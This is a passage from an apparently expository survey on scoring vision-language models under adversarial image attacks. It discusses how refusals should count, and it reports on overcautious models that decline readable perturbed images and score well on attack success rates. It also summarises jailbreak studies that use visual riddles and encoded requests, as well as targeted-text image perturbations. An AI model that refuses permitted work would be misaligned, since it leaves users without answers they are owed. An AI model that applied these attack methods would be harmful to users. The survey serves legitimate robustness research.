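Only replies in the last class count as successful attacks. In Geng and colleagues' example of an irrelevant reply, the model called the image a "close-up of a colorful, patterned fabric with a checkered design". That may be a fair description of the pattern, but it didn't help the attacker. They also report a recognition rate, which counts replies in the three classes other than irrelevant replies, to show how often the model recognised the instruction.

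*Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that would credit false descriptions as well as flags. Its defence replaces 0.5% of an image's pixels with averages of their neighbours. When the attacker is aiming for a particular label, the attack counts as successful only if that label's keyword appears in the reply. A reply that the image is too noisy would therefore count as a successful defence, and so would a confident description of an object that is neither in the image nor the attacker's target. The reported success rate, over 87% on average, does not show how many of the defended replies were right. The paper also reports that accuracy on clean images barely changed. It notes that some rival defences left models giving no reply or garbled text, and a score based on keywords alone would count those failures as successful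 defences.

Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, object to merging these outcomes. They separate refusals, successful attacks and "instruction non-following", where the reply neither refuses nor complies, and they argue that non-following should not count as an implicit refusal or a failed attack. The rules differ as follows:

| Scoring rule | The model declines | The model misreads the image | Clean images |
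|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and Feizi | No error | Error if it gives a wrong label | Wrong labels and abstentions both count as errors |
| Brown and colleagues | Defence holds | One confident mistake breaks the defence | 80% accuracy required |
| Geng and colleagues | Failed attack | Failed attack, with recognition reported separately | Not part of the score |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Failed attack | Failed attack unless the attacker's content appears | Accuracy reported separately |
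| Ren and colleagues | Refusal | Separate category | Not part of the score |

None of the five rules penalizes a model for declining. They differ on whether to penalize a model that misreads the image, mainly because they are meant to protect different victims. A misreading harms a user who wants to know what a photograph shows, but it hinders an attacker who wants harmful text.

Some earlier studies of harmful output went the other way and treated misreadings as successful attacks. They searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counted every reply without one as a success. Ren and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, refused 20% of their harmful requests, failed to follow 76% and complied with 4%. That is the lowest attack success rate of the four models they tested. If every reply that they did not label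 a refusal counted as a success, its rate would be 80%, the highest of the four. (A keyword search might give a lower figure, because some of Llama's off-topic replies were misplaced refusals. Asked what text an image contained, it said that it could not provide personal identity.)

### When a model fails to read the image

A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the model understood a harmful request and declined it, or that it never understood the request. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, labelled the two outcomes separately. In one of their tests, the model had to solve riddles whose answers supplied the missing words of a harmful request. The riddles came as pictures or as text. In another, the request was in a simple written code, and the model received the key. Three language models judged each reply,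 with these results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic:

| Form of the request | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual riddles | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Text riddles | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| Text code | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |

The model looks about equally safe against visual riddles and the text code if we count only compliance. But it almost always understood the code and refused, whereas it misunderstood about two thirds of the visual riddles and refused only a quarter. It complied with visual riddles less often than text ones, but extra caution about pictures can't explain this, because it also refused them less often.

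Azulay and colleagues conclude that such failures may reflect weak visual reasoning, and that the attacks could therefore work better as models improve. The text riddles give some idea of what might happen, since Claude complied about four times as often where it misunderstood less.

But misreading may not explain the whole difference. Among replies not labelled as misunderstandings, Claude complied with 17% of the visual riddles and 35% of the text ones. It may have been more careful with pictures it understood, or the visual riddles it solved may have been those with the most obviously harmful answers. The label is also imperfect, since the judges were unanimous on 84.3% of the replies they checked, and almost a third of their disagreements were over whether a reply was a refusal or a misunderstanding.

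The same problem appears when comparing models. In one test by Geng and colleagues, with no text beside the image, the attack succeeded on 27.5% of instructions with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and on 30.9% with a 13-billion-parameter InternVL model. But LLaVA recognised only 42.7% of the instructions in any of five attempts, while InternVL recognised 80.6%. So InternVL recognised about half of all the instructions without producing anything harmful, while LLaVA did so for only 15%. The larger LLaVA-1.5 recognised more instructions than either model (91.7%) but was much less safe, with the attack succeeding on 74.2%.

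A defender can even lower the attack success rate by making images harder to read. When Geng and colleagues added strong random noise to their adversarial images, the larger LLaVA's recognition rate fell from 98.5% to 8.2%, and the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 81.3% to 5.9%. A filter that checks the model's output brought the success rate down to 11.1% without affecting recognition. The noise lowered the success rate more than the filter did, but it did so by keeping the model from reading the instruction.

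Defenders of the view can reply that the harm was still avoided. An attacker who receives a description of patterned fabric has no instructions for a crime, whatever the reason. This is a good answer for someone estimating how often an attack works on a model already in use, and Azulay and colleagues count misunderstandings as failed attacks. It is much less reassuring about the model's successor, which may read the same image correctly.

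The reply is also stronger for harmful text than for false descriptions. If an attacker wants a perturbed panda described as a fire engine and the model calls it a teapot, the attack has missed its target but the user is still misled. If the model instead abstains and reports that noise makes the image unreadable, the user is warned of a problem, even if the model hasn't detected an attack. The two arguments for the view therefore support counting abstentions as defences, but not counting every missed target as one.

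The abstentions may not last. If a model abstains only because an attack is crude, a better attack may get a confident wrong answer from it. With the fine detail that M-Attack adds, 95% of GPT-4o's replies matched the attacker's target, so at most 5% can have been abstentions. The added detail made little difference on Claude 3.5, so earlier attacks on that model failed mainly for other reasons.

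## The view that a flag is a failure when the image is still readable

A person who looks at a slightly perturbed photograph of a panda usually still sees a panda. On this view, a robust model should still describe a panda, because its output shouldn't depend on changes that don't matter to a person. If the model replies that the image is too noisy to describe, the user doesn't get the description that the model would have given for the clean photograph. The attack has stopped the model from doing its job, even if the attacker wanted a specific wrong description, such as a fire engine.

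The reply is also wrong about the image. It may accurately reflect the model's own difficulty, since the perturbation may have left the model with tokens it can't interpret. But a patient who tells an optician that the bottom line of a sharp chart is blurred is being honest too, and the optician, knowing the chart is sharp, learns something about the patient's eyes. Similarly, an abstention can be honest and better than a guess, and still show that the model isn't robust.

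Formally, this view takes Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarial error and drops the condition that excuses abstentions:

$$R_{\text{strict}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x}) \neq y\}$$

On this view, an abstention is another answer that isn't $y$. A flag is a failure only when it is given in place of the correct description, so "The picture is rather grainy, but it shows a giant panda" passes.

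### What people notice and what they can name

The argument applies only if people can still read the image, and a perturbation budget doesn't guarantee that. Showing people the perturbed images and asking what is in them would test this directly, but Zhao and colleagues asked a different question in their two studies of M-Attack-V2.

In the study described earlier, the participants who caught 42% of the perturbed images at 16 levels wrongly called only 2% of the clean ones perturbed. At 8 levels, they did so for about 7% of the clean ones. They knew to look for perturbations, so someone glancing at a photograph would probably notice fewer.

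The other study reported a figure of about 30%, which is not a detection rate. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. All the images were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | Share of its images picked | Average change per pixel value |
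|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14 levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15 levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 10 levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 8 levels |

(The average changes are converted from the distances that Zhao and colleagues report for their main experiment.) Everyone had to pick 20 of the 40 images, so the four percentages average 50% however visible the noise was. The 32% therefore means that M-Attack-V2's images looked less altered than AnyAttack's and SSA-CWA's, not that people would notice 32% of them among clean photographs. The table still shows that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

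Noticing a perturbation and being able to name the object are different measures. Someone can see that a photograph is grainy and still recognise the panda in it. A reader can also fail to notice that a few changed strokes have turned a handwritten 3 into a convincing 8, and so give the wrong digit.

For ordinary photographs with small perturbations, though, people's failure to notice the change is reasonable indirect evidence that the image is still readable. This covers the 58% of images that participants missed at 16 levels, but not the 42% they caught. Xu and colleagues' volunteers did name the contents of perturbed images, and lost little accuracy as the perturbation budget rose, but they were experts viewing images from a different attack. It seems likely that most photographs perturbed at 16 levels remain readable, but the evidence is too weak to fully support the argument.

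### The model that refuses everything

A model that answers every image with "This is too noisy to describe" never gives a wrong description, so if only wrong descriptions count as successful attacks, its attack success rate is 0%, the best possible score. It never gives a right description either, so its robust accuracy is also 0%, the worst possible score.

Supporters of abstention try to exclude this case with requirements on clean images. Laidlaw and Feizi add $\lambda$ times the adversarial error to the clean error, so lower scores are better. The model that always refuses scores $1 + \lambda \times 0 = 1$. Their CARL classifier that got 52.8% of clean images right, with an adversarial error of 12.1%, scores $0.472 + 0.121\lambda$, which is better than constant refusal only if $\lambda$ is less than about 4.4. The five other CIFAR-10 classifiers in the earlier table score worse than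 constant refusal at even lower weights. By this formula, anyone who considers an adversarial error five times as bad as a clean one should prefer the model that refuses everything to all six.

A minimum accuracy on clean images, such as the 80% in Brown and colleagues' contest, excludes constant refusal whatever the weights. Partial versions still pass:

| Model | Clean images right | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
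|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Describes 80% of clean images, refuses the rest and all perturbed ones | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Describes all clean images, refuses all perturbed ones | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Describes all clean images and 60% of perturbed ones, misdescribes the rest | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The model describes every clean image correctly, so no requirement on clean images can exclude it. Yet it can't describe a perturbed image of a panda that a child could recognize.

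Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study could partly do this kind of sorting. At 16 levels, they called 42% of the adversarial images perturbed, but only 2% of the clean ones. A model that declined exactly those images would easily meet an 80% requirement on clean images, even if people could read every image it declined. To catch such a model, a test has to require right answers on the perturbed images.

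### Trading clean errors for adversarial ones

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) study what happens as a classifier abstains more. They define the two errors as Laidlaw and Feizi do, so an abstention counts as an error on unperturbed inputs but not on perturbed ones. They reason that abstaining is better than a wrong decision and worse than a right one, and that these definitions keep a classifier from gaining by always abstaining or never abstaining.

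Their classifier chooses between two classes, with a fixed boundary and a region where it abstains. They prove that enlarging the region raises the clean error and lowers the adversarial error, wherever the region lies. Suppose the enlargement adds a part $A_0$, where the classifier used to answer "class 0", and a part $A_1$, where it used to answer "class 1". Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of the two classes, $f_0$ and $f_1$ the densities of their clean inputs, and $\tilde{f}_0$ and $\tilde{f}_1$ the densities after the attack. Then

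$$\Delta e_{\text{clean}} = p_0\!\int_{A_0}\! f_0 + p_1\!\int_{A_1}\! f_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta e_{\text{adv}} = -\,p_0\!\int_{A_1}\! \tilde{f}_0 - p_1\!\int_{A_0}\! \tilde{f}_1$$

The clean error rises by the share of clean inputs that the classifier used to get right in the added region. The adversarial error falls by the share of perturbed inputs that it used to get wrong there. (The published proof has $A_0$ and $A_1$ the other way round in the second formula, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

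In Al Makdah and colleagues' example, each input is a single number $x \ge 0$, and the two classes are equally common. Both follow exponential distributions, with density $\rho e^{-\rho x}$ and mean $1/\rho$. The rate $\rho$ is 1.5 for class 0 and 0.5 for class 1, so class 0 tends to have smaller values. The attack changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7, which brings the classes closer together. On clean inputs, the best boundary is at $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The classifier answers "class 0" below it and "class 1" above it, and is wrong 31% of the time, which matches the start of the paper's published curve.

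If the classifier abstains whenever $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, on either side of the boundary, the errors are

$$e_{\text{clean}} = \tfrac12 e^{-1.5\,l} + \tfrac12\left(1-e^{-0.5\,u}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac12 e^{-1.2\,u} + \tfrac12\left(1-e^{-0.7\,l}\right)$$

For two zones chosen as illustrations, and for the extremes, this gives:

| Abstains when $x$ is | Clean error | Perturbed: wrong | Perturbed: right | Perturbed: abstained |
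|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 31% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| between 0.6 and 1.6 | 48% | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| between 0.3 and 2.3 | 66% | 13% | 25% | 62% |
| anything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The "wrong" column is Al Makdah and colleagues' adversarial error, and the "right" column is robust accuracy. Both fall with every row, so adversarial error improves while robust accuracy gets worse. Introducing the narrower zone reduces wrong answers to perturbed inputs by 16 points and right answers by 18.

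The trade-off therefore depends on not counting abstentions as adversarial errors. If they did count, a wider abstention zone would raise both errors, and the best classifier would never abstain. The strict view thus has the awkward consequence of rewarding models for guessing, since a guess may be right but abstaining always counts as a failure.

Al Makdah and colleagues also ask where to place the abstention zone when clean error is capped. The best zone brings clean error up to the cap. Its edges on either side of the boundary are set so that a small increase in clean error would reduce adversarial error by the same amount at either edge. A cap therefore rules out the classifier that always abstains, but the best-scoring classifier still abstains as much as the cap allows. The researchers found the same trade-off between clean and adversarial error in four classifiers trained on handwritten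 digits, which abstained when their highest class probability fell below a threshold.

The theorem doesn't rule out a model that abstains only on perturbed images. In the example, clean and perturbed inputs cover the same range of numbers, so a model that abstains on any part of that range abstains on both kinds. If an attack left traces that never occur in clean images, a model could abstain when it detected them without increasing its error on clean images.

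### Tests that require the right answer

Some researchers avoid these problems by asking for correct answers on perturbed images. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *REVAL*, put true-or-false, multiple-choice and open questions about pictures to 26 models. They used clean, corrupted and adversarial versions of the images, with 28,217 samples in each condition, and scored the answers from 0 to 100. All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. These are some of the results:

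| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XL | 66.5 | 67.6 | 33.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 71.4 | 72.1 | 30.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.2 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.5 | 73.5 |

The researchers built the attack on InstructBLIP's image encoder. InternLM-XComposer uses the same type of encoder and lost 41 points. Models with other encoders faced only a transfer attack and typically lost 2 to 5 points. GPT-4o's small loss is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially since 95% of its replies matched the attacker's target under M-Attack.

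These five models scored within about a point of their clean-image results on the corrupted images, so the damage was mild enough that they could still read them. If one of the models had started declining such images as too noisy, it would mostly have given up answers it could get right, and its score would have fallen.

However, REVAL's scores don't separate refusals from mistakes. InternLM-XComposer's score would have fallen to 30 whether it had misidentified the objects or declined to answer. Policy refusals also lower the scores. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that commercial models did worse than some open ones on questions about people's race, age and gender, which they attribute to more conservative replies. Comparing clean and adversarial scores should remove most of this effect, since a model that declines questions about a person's age will presumably do so in both conditions.

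In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) show more directly what an attack success rate can miss. They tested versions of LLaVA with image encoders trained to resist perturbations. Two of the encoders, TeCoA and FARE, come from earlier work that briefly retrained an existing CLIP encoder on adversarial images. For ΔLLaVA, Wang and colleagues trained their own encoder on adversarial images from the start. For Δ²LLaVA, they also used adversarial images when teaching the full model to follow instructions.

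The attacker tried to make each model output an exact text, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." Any other output counted as a failed attack. The researchers used six target texts with ten images each. They also scored the replies as captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote. Unmodified LLaVA scores 121.7 on clean photographs from the same collection.

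| Model | 4/255: attack success | 4/255: caption score | 8/255: attack success | 8/255: caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary encoder | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 0% | 65.2 | 0% | 54.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 0% | 80.4 | 1.7% | 57.9 |
| ΔLLaVA | 0% | 121.1 | 1.7% | 103.5 |
| Δ²LLaVA (trained at 8/255) | 0% | 107.8 | 0% | 94.5 |

At 4/255, all four hardened models have the same attack success rate, although ΔLLaVA's caption score is nearly twice that of the TeCoA version. At 8/255, the TeCoA version looks slightly more robust than ΔLLaVA by attack success rate, but its caption score is about half as high. (A rate of 1.7% is one success in 60.) In one failed attack at 8/255, the FARE version described a white duck on a pavement as "A white sheep is walking on a road." Wang and colleagues warn that attack success rate is biased towards models that refuse or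 give irrelevant replies, which are "always safe but not helpful at all".

Their results also suggest that asking for right answers isn't unreasonable. Under an untargeted attack at 4/255, unmodified LLaVA's caption score fell from 121.7 to 4.4, while ΔLLaVA's fell only from 120.1 to 100.1. At 8/255, Δ²LLaVA still scored 81.3, against 108.6 on clean images. Δ²LLaVA's extra training made its captions of clean images worse than ΔLLaVA's, and neither model kept its full score under attack, but much of the content was still readable, and better training let the models read it.

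### When the perturbation destroys the content

The main reply to this view is that some perturbations remove what the picture showed. If noise completely covers the panda, nobody can tell what was there, so there is no correct description to demand. A scorer who insists on "panda" would reward a model that guessed from bamboo at the edge of the frame and penalise one that correctly reported that the image was unreadable.

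Other perturbations add content that people can see. When Wang and colleagues attacked their Δ²LLaVA models at 16/255, the perturbed images seemed to contain at least parts of the attacker's sentence as visible text, apparently because the models resist fainter noise. A person shown such an image might mention the letters, and a good description would include them. The assumption that the change doesn't matter to a person therefore fails here, even though 16/255 is the budget that most of the studies of commercial chatbots used.

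This reply is compatible with the view, under which a flag is a failure only when the image is still readable. But applying the view then requires checking whether the perturbed image is readable. REVAL doesn't check this and marks answers to adversarial images by what the clean originals showed, as the strict error formula does. That is probably right nearly all the time for small budgets, but for large budgets or severe blur it could count a truthful "I can't tell" as a failure.

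Readability also depends on the reader. Zhao and colleagues ran their attack on chest X-rays as well as ordinary photographs. Most people can't interpret even a clean X-ray, but a radiologist may still be able to interpret a perturbed one. For a medical model, the sensible standard is whether a radiologist can read the image.

Even with the right readers, an image won't always be clearly readable or unreadable. If six people out of ten can name the animal in a badly damaged photograph, a strict rule still has to treat the image as either readable, which makes every abstention a failure, or unreadable, which excuses them all. The rule in the third view would avoid that choice because it bases the size of the penalty on how damaged the image is.

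## The view that it depends on the damage and on the cost of a refusal

On the third view, a scorer should penalize a model more for declining to describe a barely altered image of a panda than for declining to describe one covered in noise. The penalty should also depend on how much harm a refusal does compared with a wrong answer. Researchers have mostly developed these two ideas separately, and for image classifiers rather than chatbots.

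### Charging for refusals of slightly altered images

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that earlier work, including Laidlaw and Feizi's, does not penalize a model for rejecting a perturbed image, however small the perturbation. Rejections can cause problems in practice. For example, if a self-driving system rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to step in and adjust the speed.

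Their main example is CCAT, a method from 2020 that rejects images when a specially trained classifier has low confidence. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images. When rejecting a perturbed digit didn't count as a failure, it withstood attack on 75.5% of digits, even though the attacker could change each pixel by 40% of the brightness range. But for 99.3% of the digits, an attacker could trigger a rejection with a change of at most 2% of the range, or about 5 levels out of 255. CCAT therefore comes close to the model that describes every clean image and refuses every perturbed one.

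Chen and colleagues' remedy is a cut-off, $\alpha_0$, between 0 and 1. If $r$ is the largest change to any pixel, the cost of a rejection under their "step" rule is

$$\ell^{\text{rej}}(r) = \mathbf{1}\{r \le \alpha_0\epsilon\}$$

A wrong label costs 1 anywhere within the perturbation budget, and a right one costs nothing. The total robust loss assumes that the attacker finds the most costly perturbation for each image:

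$$L_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert \tilde{x}-x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(\tilde{x}) = y \\ \ell^{\text{rej}}(\lVert \tilde{x}-x \rVert_\infty) & \text{if } f \text{ abstains on } \tilde{x} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon = 16/255$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, the cut-off is 8 levels:

| Largest change to any pixel | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
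|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 levels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 to 16 levels | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting $\alpha_0 = 1$ gives the strict error, and setting it to 0 charges only for abstaining on the clean image.

Since nobody knows the right cut-off for every use, Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the error at all of them, as a curve. For each $\alpha$, the curve of robust error gives the share of images on which an attacker can get either a wrong label within $\epsilon$ or an abstention within $\alpha\epsilon$:

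$$R(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert x'-x \rVert_\infty \le \alpha\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \ne y\} \ \vee \max_{\lVert x''-x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'') \ne y \text{ and } f \text{ does not abstain on } x''\} \right]$$

Here $\vee$ means the larger of the two terms. Under the step rule, the total robust loss is the height of this curve at $\alpha_0$.

Suppose an attacker with a budget of 16 levels works on 100 photographs that the model describes correctly when clean. He can make it describe only 20 of them wrongly. Of the other 80, he can make it abstain on 10 with a change of 4 levels and on another 30 with a change of 12. It describes the remaining 40 correctly whatever he does. The curve starts at 20%, rises to 30% at $\alpha = 0.25$ and reaches 60% at $\alpha = 0.75$. With $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, the loss is 30%.

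A step is a crude measure of damage because it assigns an abstention at 8 levels the same loss as a wrong answer, but assigns one at 9 levels no loss. Chen and colleagues also define a ramp, $\ell^{\text{rej}}(r) = (1 - r/\epsilon)^t$, which falls gradually from 1 on a clean image to 0 at the full budget. With $t = 1$, an abstention has a loss of 0.75 at 4 levels and 0.25 at 12, so the total loss in the example is 20 + 7.5 + 7.5, or 35%. The area under the curve gives the same figure, since it equals the total loss when $t = 1$.

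### When abstaining lowers the loss

Chen and colleagues show that penalizing refusals need not remove the reason to abstain, though Al Makdah and colleagues' trade-off might suggest that it does. Suppose a two-class classifier never abstains and labels every clean photograph correctly, and every photograph is more than 12 levels from the decision boundary. Now suppose it is modified to abstain within 4 levels of the boundary. A change of up to 8 levels leaves a photograph outside this zone, so the classifier still labels it correctly. A change of 16 levels can push the photograph past the boundary, but by less than 4 levels, so the classifier abstains instead of mislabeling it. With $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ the loss is zero, whereas the original classifier would fail on every photograph within 16 levels of the boundary.

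The abstention zone raises the strict error. An attacker with 16 levels can now cause a failure on photographs up to 20 levels from the boundary, because he only has to reach the edge of the zone. Whether the zone helps therefore depends on the cut-off, even with the same classifier and images.

### The main experiment

Chen and colleagues turned this construction into a defence called CPR. Like Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline, CPR finds images near the boundary by running a small attack on each incoming image. For colour photographs, the attack could change each pixel by up to about 1.4 levels. They chose this limit so that CPR rejected roughly 5% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly.

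To test it, they wrote attacks tailored to each defence. Some looked for small changes that would trigger a rejection, and others for confident wrong labels anywhere within the budget. If any attack succeeded on an image, the image counted as lost. These are the total robust losses on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Defence | 8/255: $\alpha_0 = 0$ | 8/255: $\alpha_0 = 0.05$ | 8/255: ramp, $t = 2$ | 16/255: $\alpha_0 = 0$ | 16/255: $\alpha_0 = 0.05$ | 16/255: ramp, $t = 2$ |
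|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rejecting at low confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.836 |

CCAT's loss at 8/255 rises from 0.723 to 1.000 when rejections within 5% of the budget count against it. Five percent of that budget is 0.4 of a brightness level, a smaller change than an 8-bit image can store. CPR's loss doesn't change, so its better score doesn't come from rejecting barely altered images. All three defences were weak at 16/255, twice the budget they were trained on.

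The published losses use values of $\alpha_0$ only up to 0.1, so they show little about a cut-off of half the budget. Chen and colleagues measured the curve there and report that CPR's robustness drops at large values of $\alpha$. The choice of rejection loss can also change the ranking. On handwritten digits, at the budget used in training, CPR had a lower loss than confidence-based rejection under the step rules but a higher one under the ramp with $t = 2$ (0.133 against 0.097). CPR tends to reject heavily perturbed digits, which were still easy to classify, and that ramp assigns a loss of 0.25 to an abstention at half the budget.

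Applying the step rule to chatbots would require more tests than the 2023 and 2025 studies ran. An attack with a budget of 16 levels normally changes at least one pixel by the full 16, so with $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ all of Bing Chat's rejections in Dong and colleagues' test would probably go unpenalized. An evaluator would have to repeat the attack at, say, 4 and 8 levels to learn whether a chatbot also refuses slightly altered pictures. The largest pixel change is also a rough measure of damage, since people found AnyAttack's images much more visibly altered than M-Attack's at the same budget.

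### When to abstain at a given cost

The other half of the view is the refusal cost, $c$. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention $c$ and a right answer nothing. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, then answering has an expected cost of $1 - p$ and abstaining costs $c$ for certain. The model should therefore abstain when

$$1 - p > c$$

that is, when the probability of error exceeds the refusal cost. If the model is 70% sure that it sees a panda, it should abstain at $c = 0.2$ and answer at $c = 0.5$.

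Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, give the two-class version of this rule and credit it to a 1970 paper by Chow. With two classes, the better guess is right at least half the time, so a model should never abstain if $c$ is above 0.5. A photograph has countless possible descriptions, so a model's best guess can be right less than half the time. If it has a 20% chance of being right, the model should abstain even at $c = 0.7$.

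Chow's rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. If a perturbation makes a model 99% sure that a panda is a fire engine, a model following the rule will answer "fire engine" at any $c$ above 0.01.

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, tried to deal with this by training on the same costs under attack. Their model has one function that picks a label and another that decides whether to reject the input. Training minimises the cost of the worst perturbation within the budget, where a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is a flat rejection loss, with the same charge for refusing a clean image as for refusing a badly damaged one. (The actual training uses a convex upper bound on this cost, which is easier to minimise.)

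Their results on a standard set of diabetes records show the effect of $c$. All the inputs were under attack:

| Refusal cost | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no abstention allowed | 0% | 0.307 |
| 0.2 | 54.9% | 0.168 |
| 0.3 | 35.5% | 0.253 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.308 |

Kato and colleagues call the last column the error, but it appears to include the penalty for abstaining, because on another dataset, at $c = 0.2$, it equals almost exactly 0.2 times the abstention rate. If it does include the penalty, the model gave a wrong label to about 6% of the diabetes inputs at $c = 0.2$ and about 15% at $c = 0.3$. When the attack was ten times as strong, the model never abstained at any of the three values of $c$, and its error was 40%.

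Their image results are weaker evidence about abstention. On the task of telling aeroplanes from other CIFAR-10 photographs, under attack at 4/255 and with $c = 0.3$, the error fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. But the comparison model could also abstain, and did so more often (4.2% of images against 2.6%). Adversarial training, which the comparison model lacked, probably accounts for most of the gain.

### The break-even cost for two chatbots

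The same costs settle how to count the refusals in Dong and colleagues' test, once someone has chosen $c$. Per 100 adversarial images, Bing Chat gave 26 wrong descriptions and 30 rejections, so its loss is $26 + 30c$. GPT-4V gave 45 wrong descriptions and no rejections, so its loss is 45 whatever the refusal cost. They tie when

$$26 + 30c = 45, \qquad c = \tfrac{19}{30} \approx 0.63$$

| Chatbot | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.2$ | $c = 0.4$ | $c = 0.6$ | $c = 0.8$ | $c = 1$ |
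|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Bing Chat | 26 | 32 | 38 | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4V | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| ERNIE Bot | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

Bing Chat did better than GPT-4V if a refusal does less than 63% of the harm of a wrong description ($c < 0.63$). Bard did better than Bing Chat at every $c$ because it gave both fewer wrong descriptions and fewer refusals, though with only 100 images, its lead at low values of $c$ could be due to chance.

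The break-even point is uncertain. If we treat the replies as independent samples, Bing Chat's lead over GPT-4V is clear at the 95% level only when $c$ is below about 0.2, and GPT-4V's lead isn't clear at any $c$ up to 1. The data therefore support choosing Bing Chat when $c$ is that low, but don't settle the choice at higher values.

GPT-4V's vague descriptions add another unknown, since its loss of 45 counts each of them in full. If 20 of those 45 replies were only vague, and a vague reply counted the same as a refusal, GPT-4V's loss would be $25 + 20c$. That is lower than Bing Chat's at every $c$, so there would be no break-even point.

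### Scoring rules that give credit for abstaining

Researchers who ask models questions about ordinary, unattacked pictures have used the same idea with the signs reversed, awarding points instead of charging costs. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, call their score effective reliability. A model gains up to 1 point for an answer that is at least partly right, depending on how many of ten human annotators gave the same answer. It gets 0 for abstaining and loses $k$ points for an answer that none of them gave. (They write the penalty as $c$, but it isn't the refusal cost.)

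To convert one into the other, measure each outcome by how far it falls short of a right answer. An abstention falls short by 1 point and a wrong answer by $1 + k$, so

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

The researchers tested four models. The most accurate, CLIP-ViL, scored about 70% when it had to answer every question. They added a small network that estimates how accurate each answer is from the model's internal representations of the picture, the question and the answer. The system abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold, which they tuned separately for each penalty.

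| Penalty $k$ | Refusal cost $c$ | Score, answering everything | Score with abstention | Questions answered | Error on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.09 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.01 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11% | 0.6% |

A model that abstained only when its answer would have been wrong would score 70 in every row, and one that always abstained would score 0. So at penalties of 10 and 100, always abstaining beats always answering. If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, users are better off without a model that is wrong 30% of the time.

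*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model the penalty in advance. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if more than $t$ confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. This is Chow's rule with $c = 1 - t$. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points and a refusal cost of 0.1. (The paper gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

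The proposal is a response to tests that mark every answer right or wrong. Such tests reward guessing, as the strict error does. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

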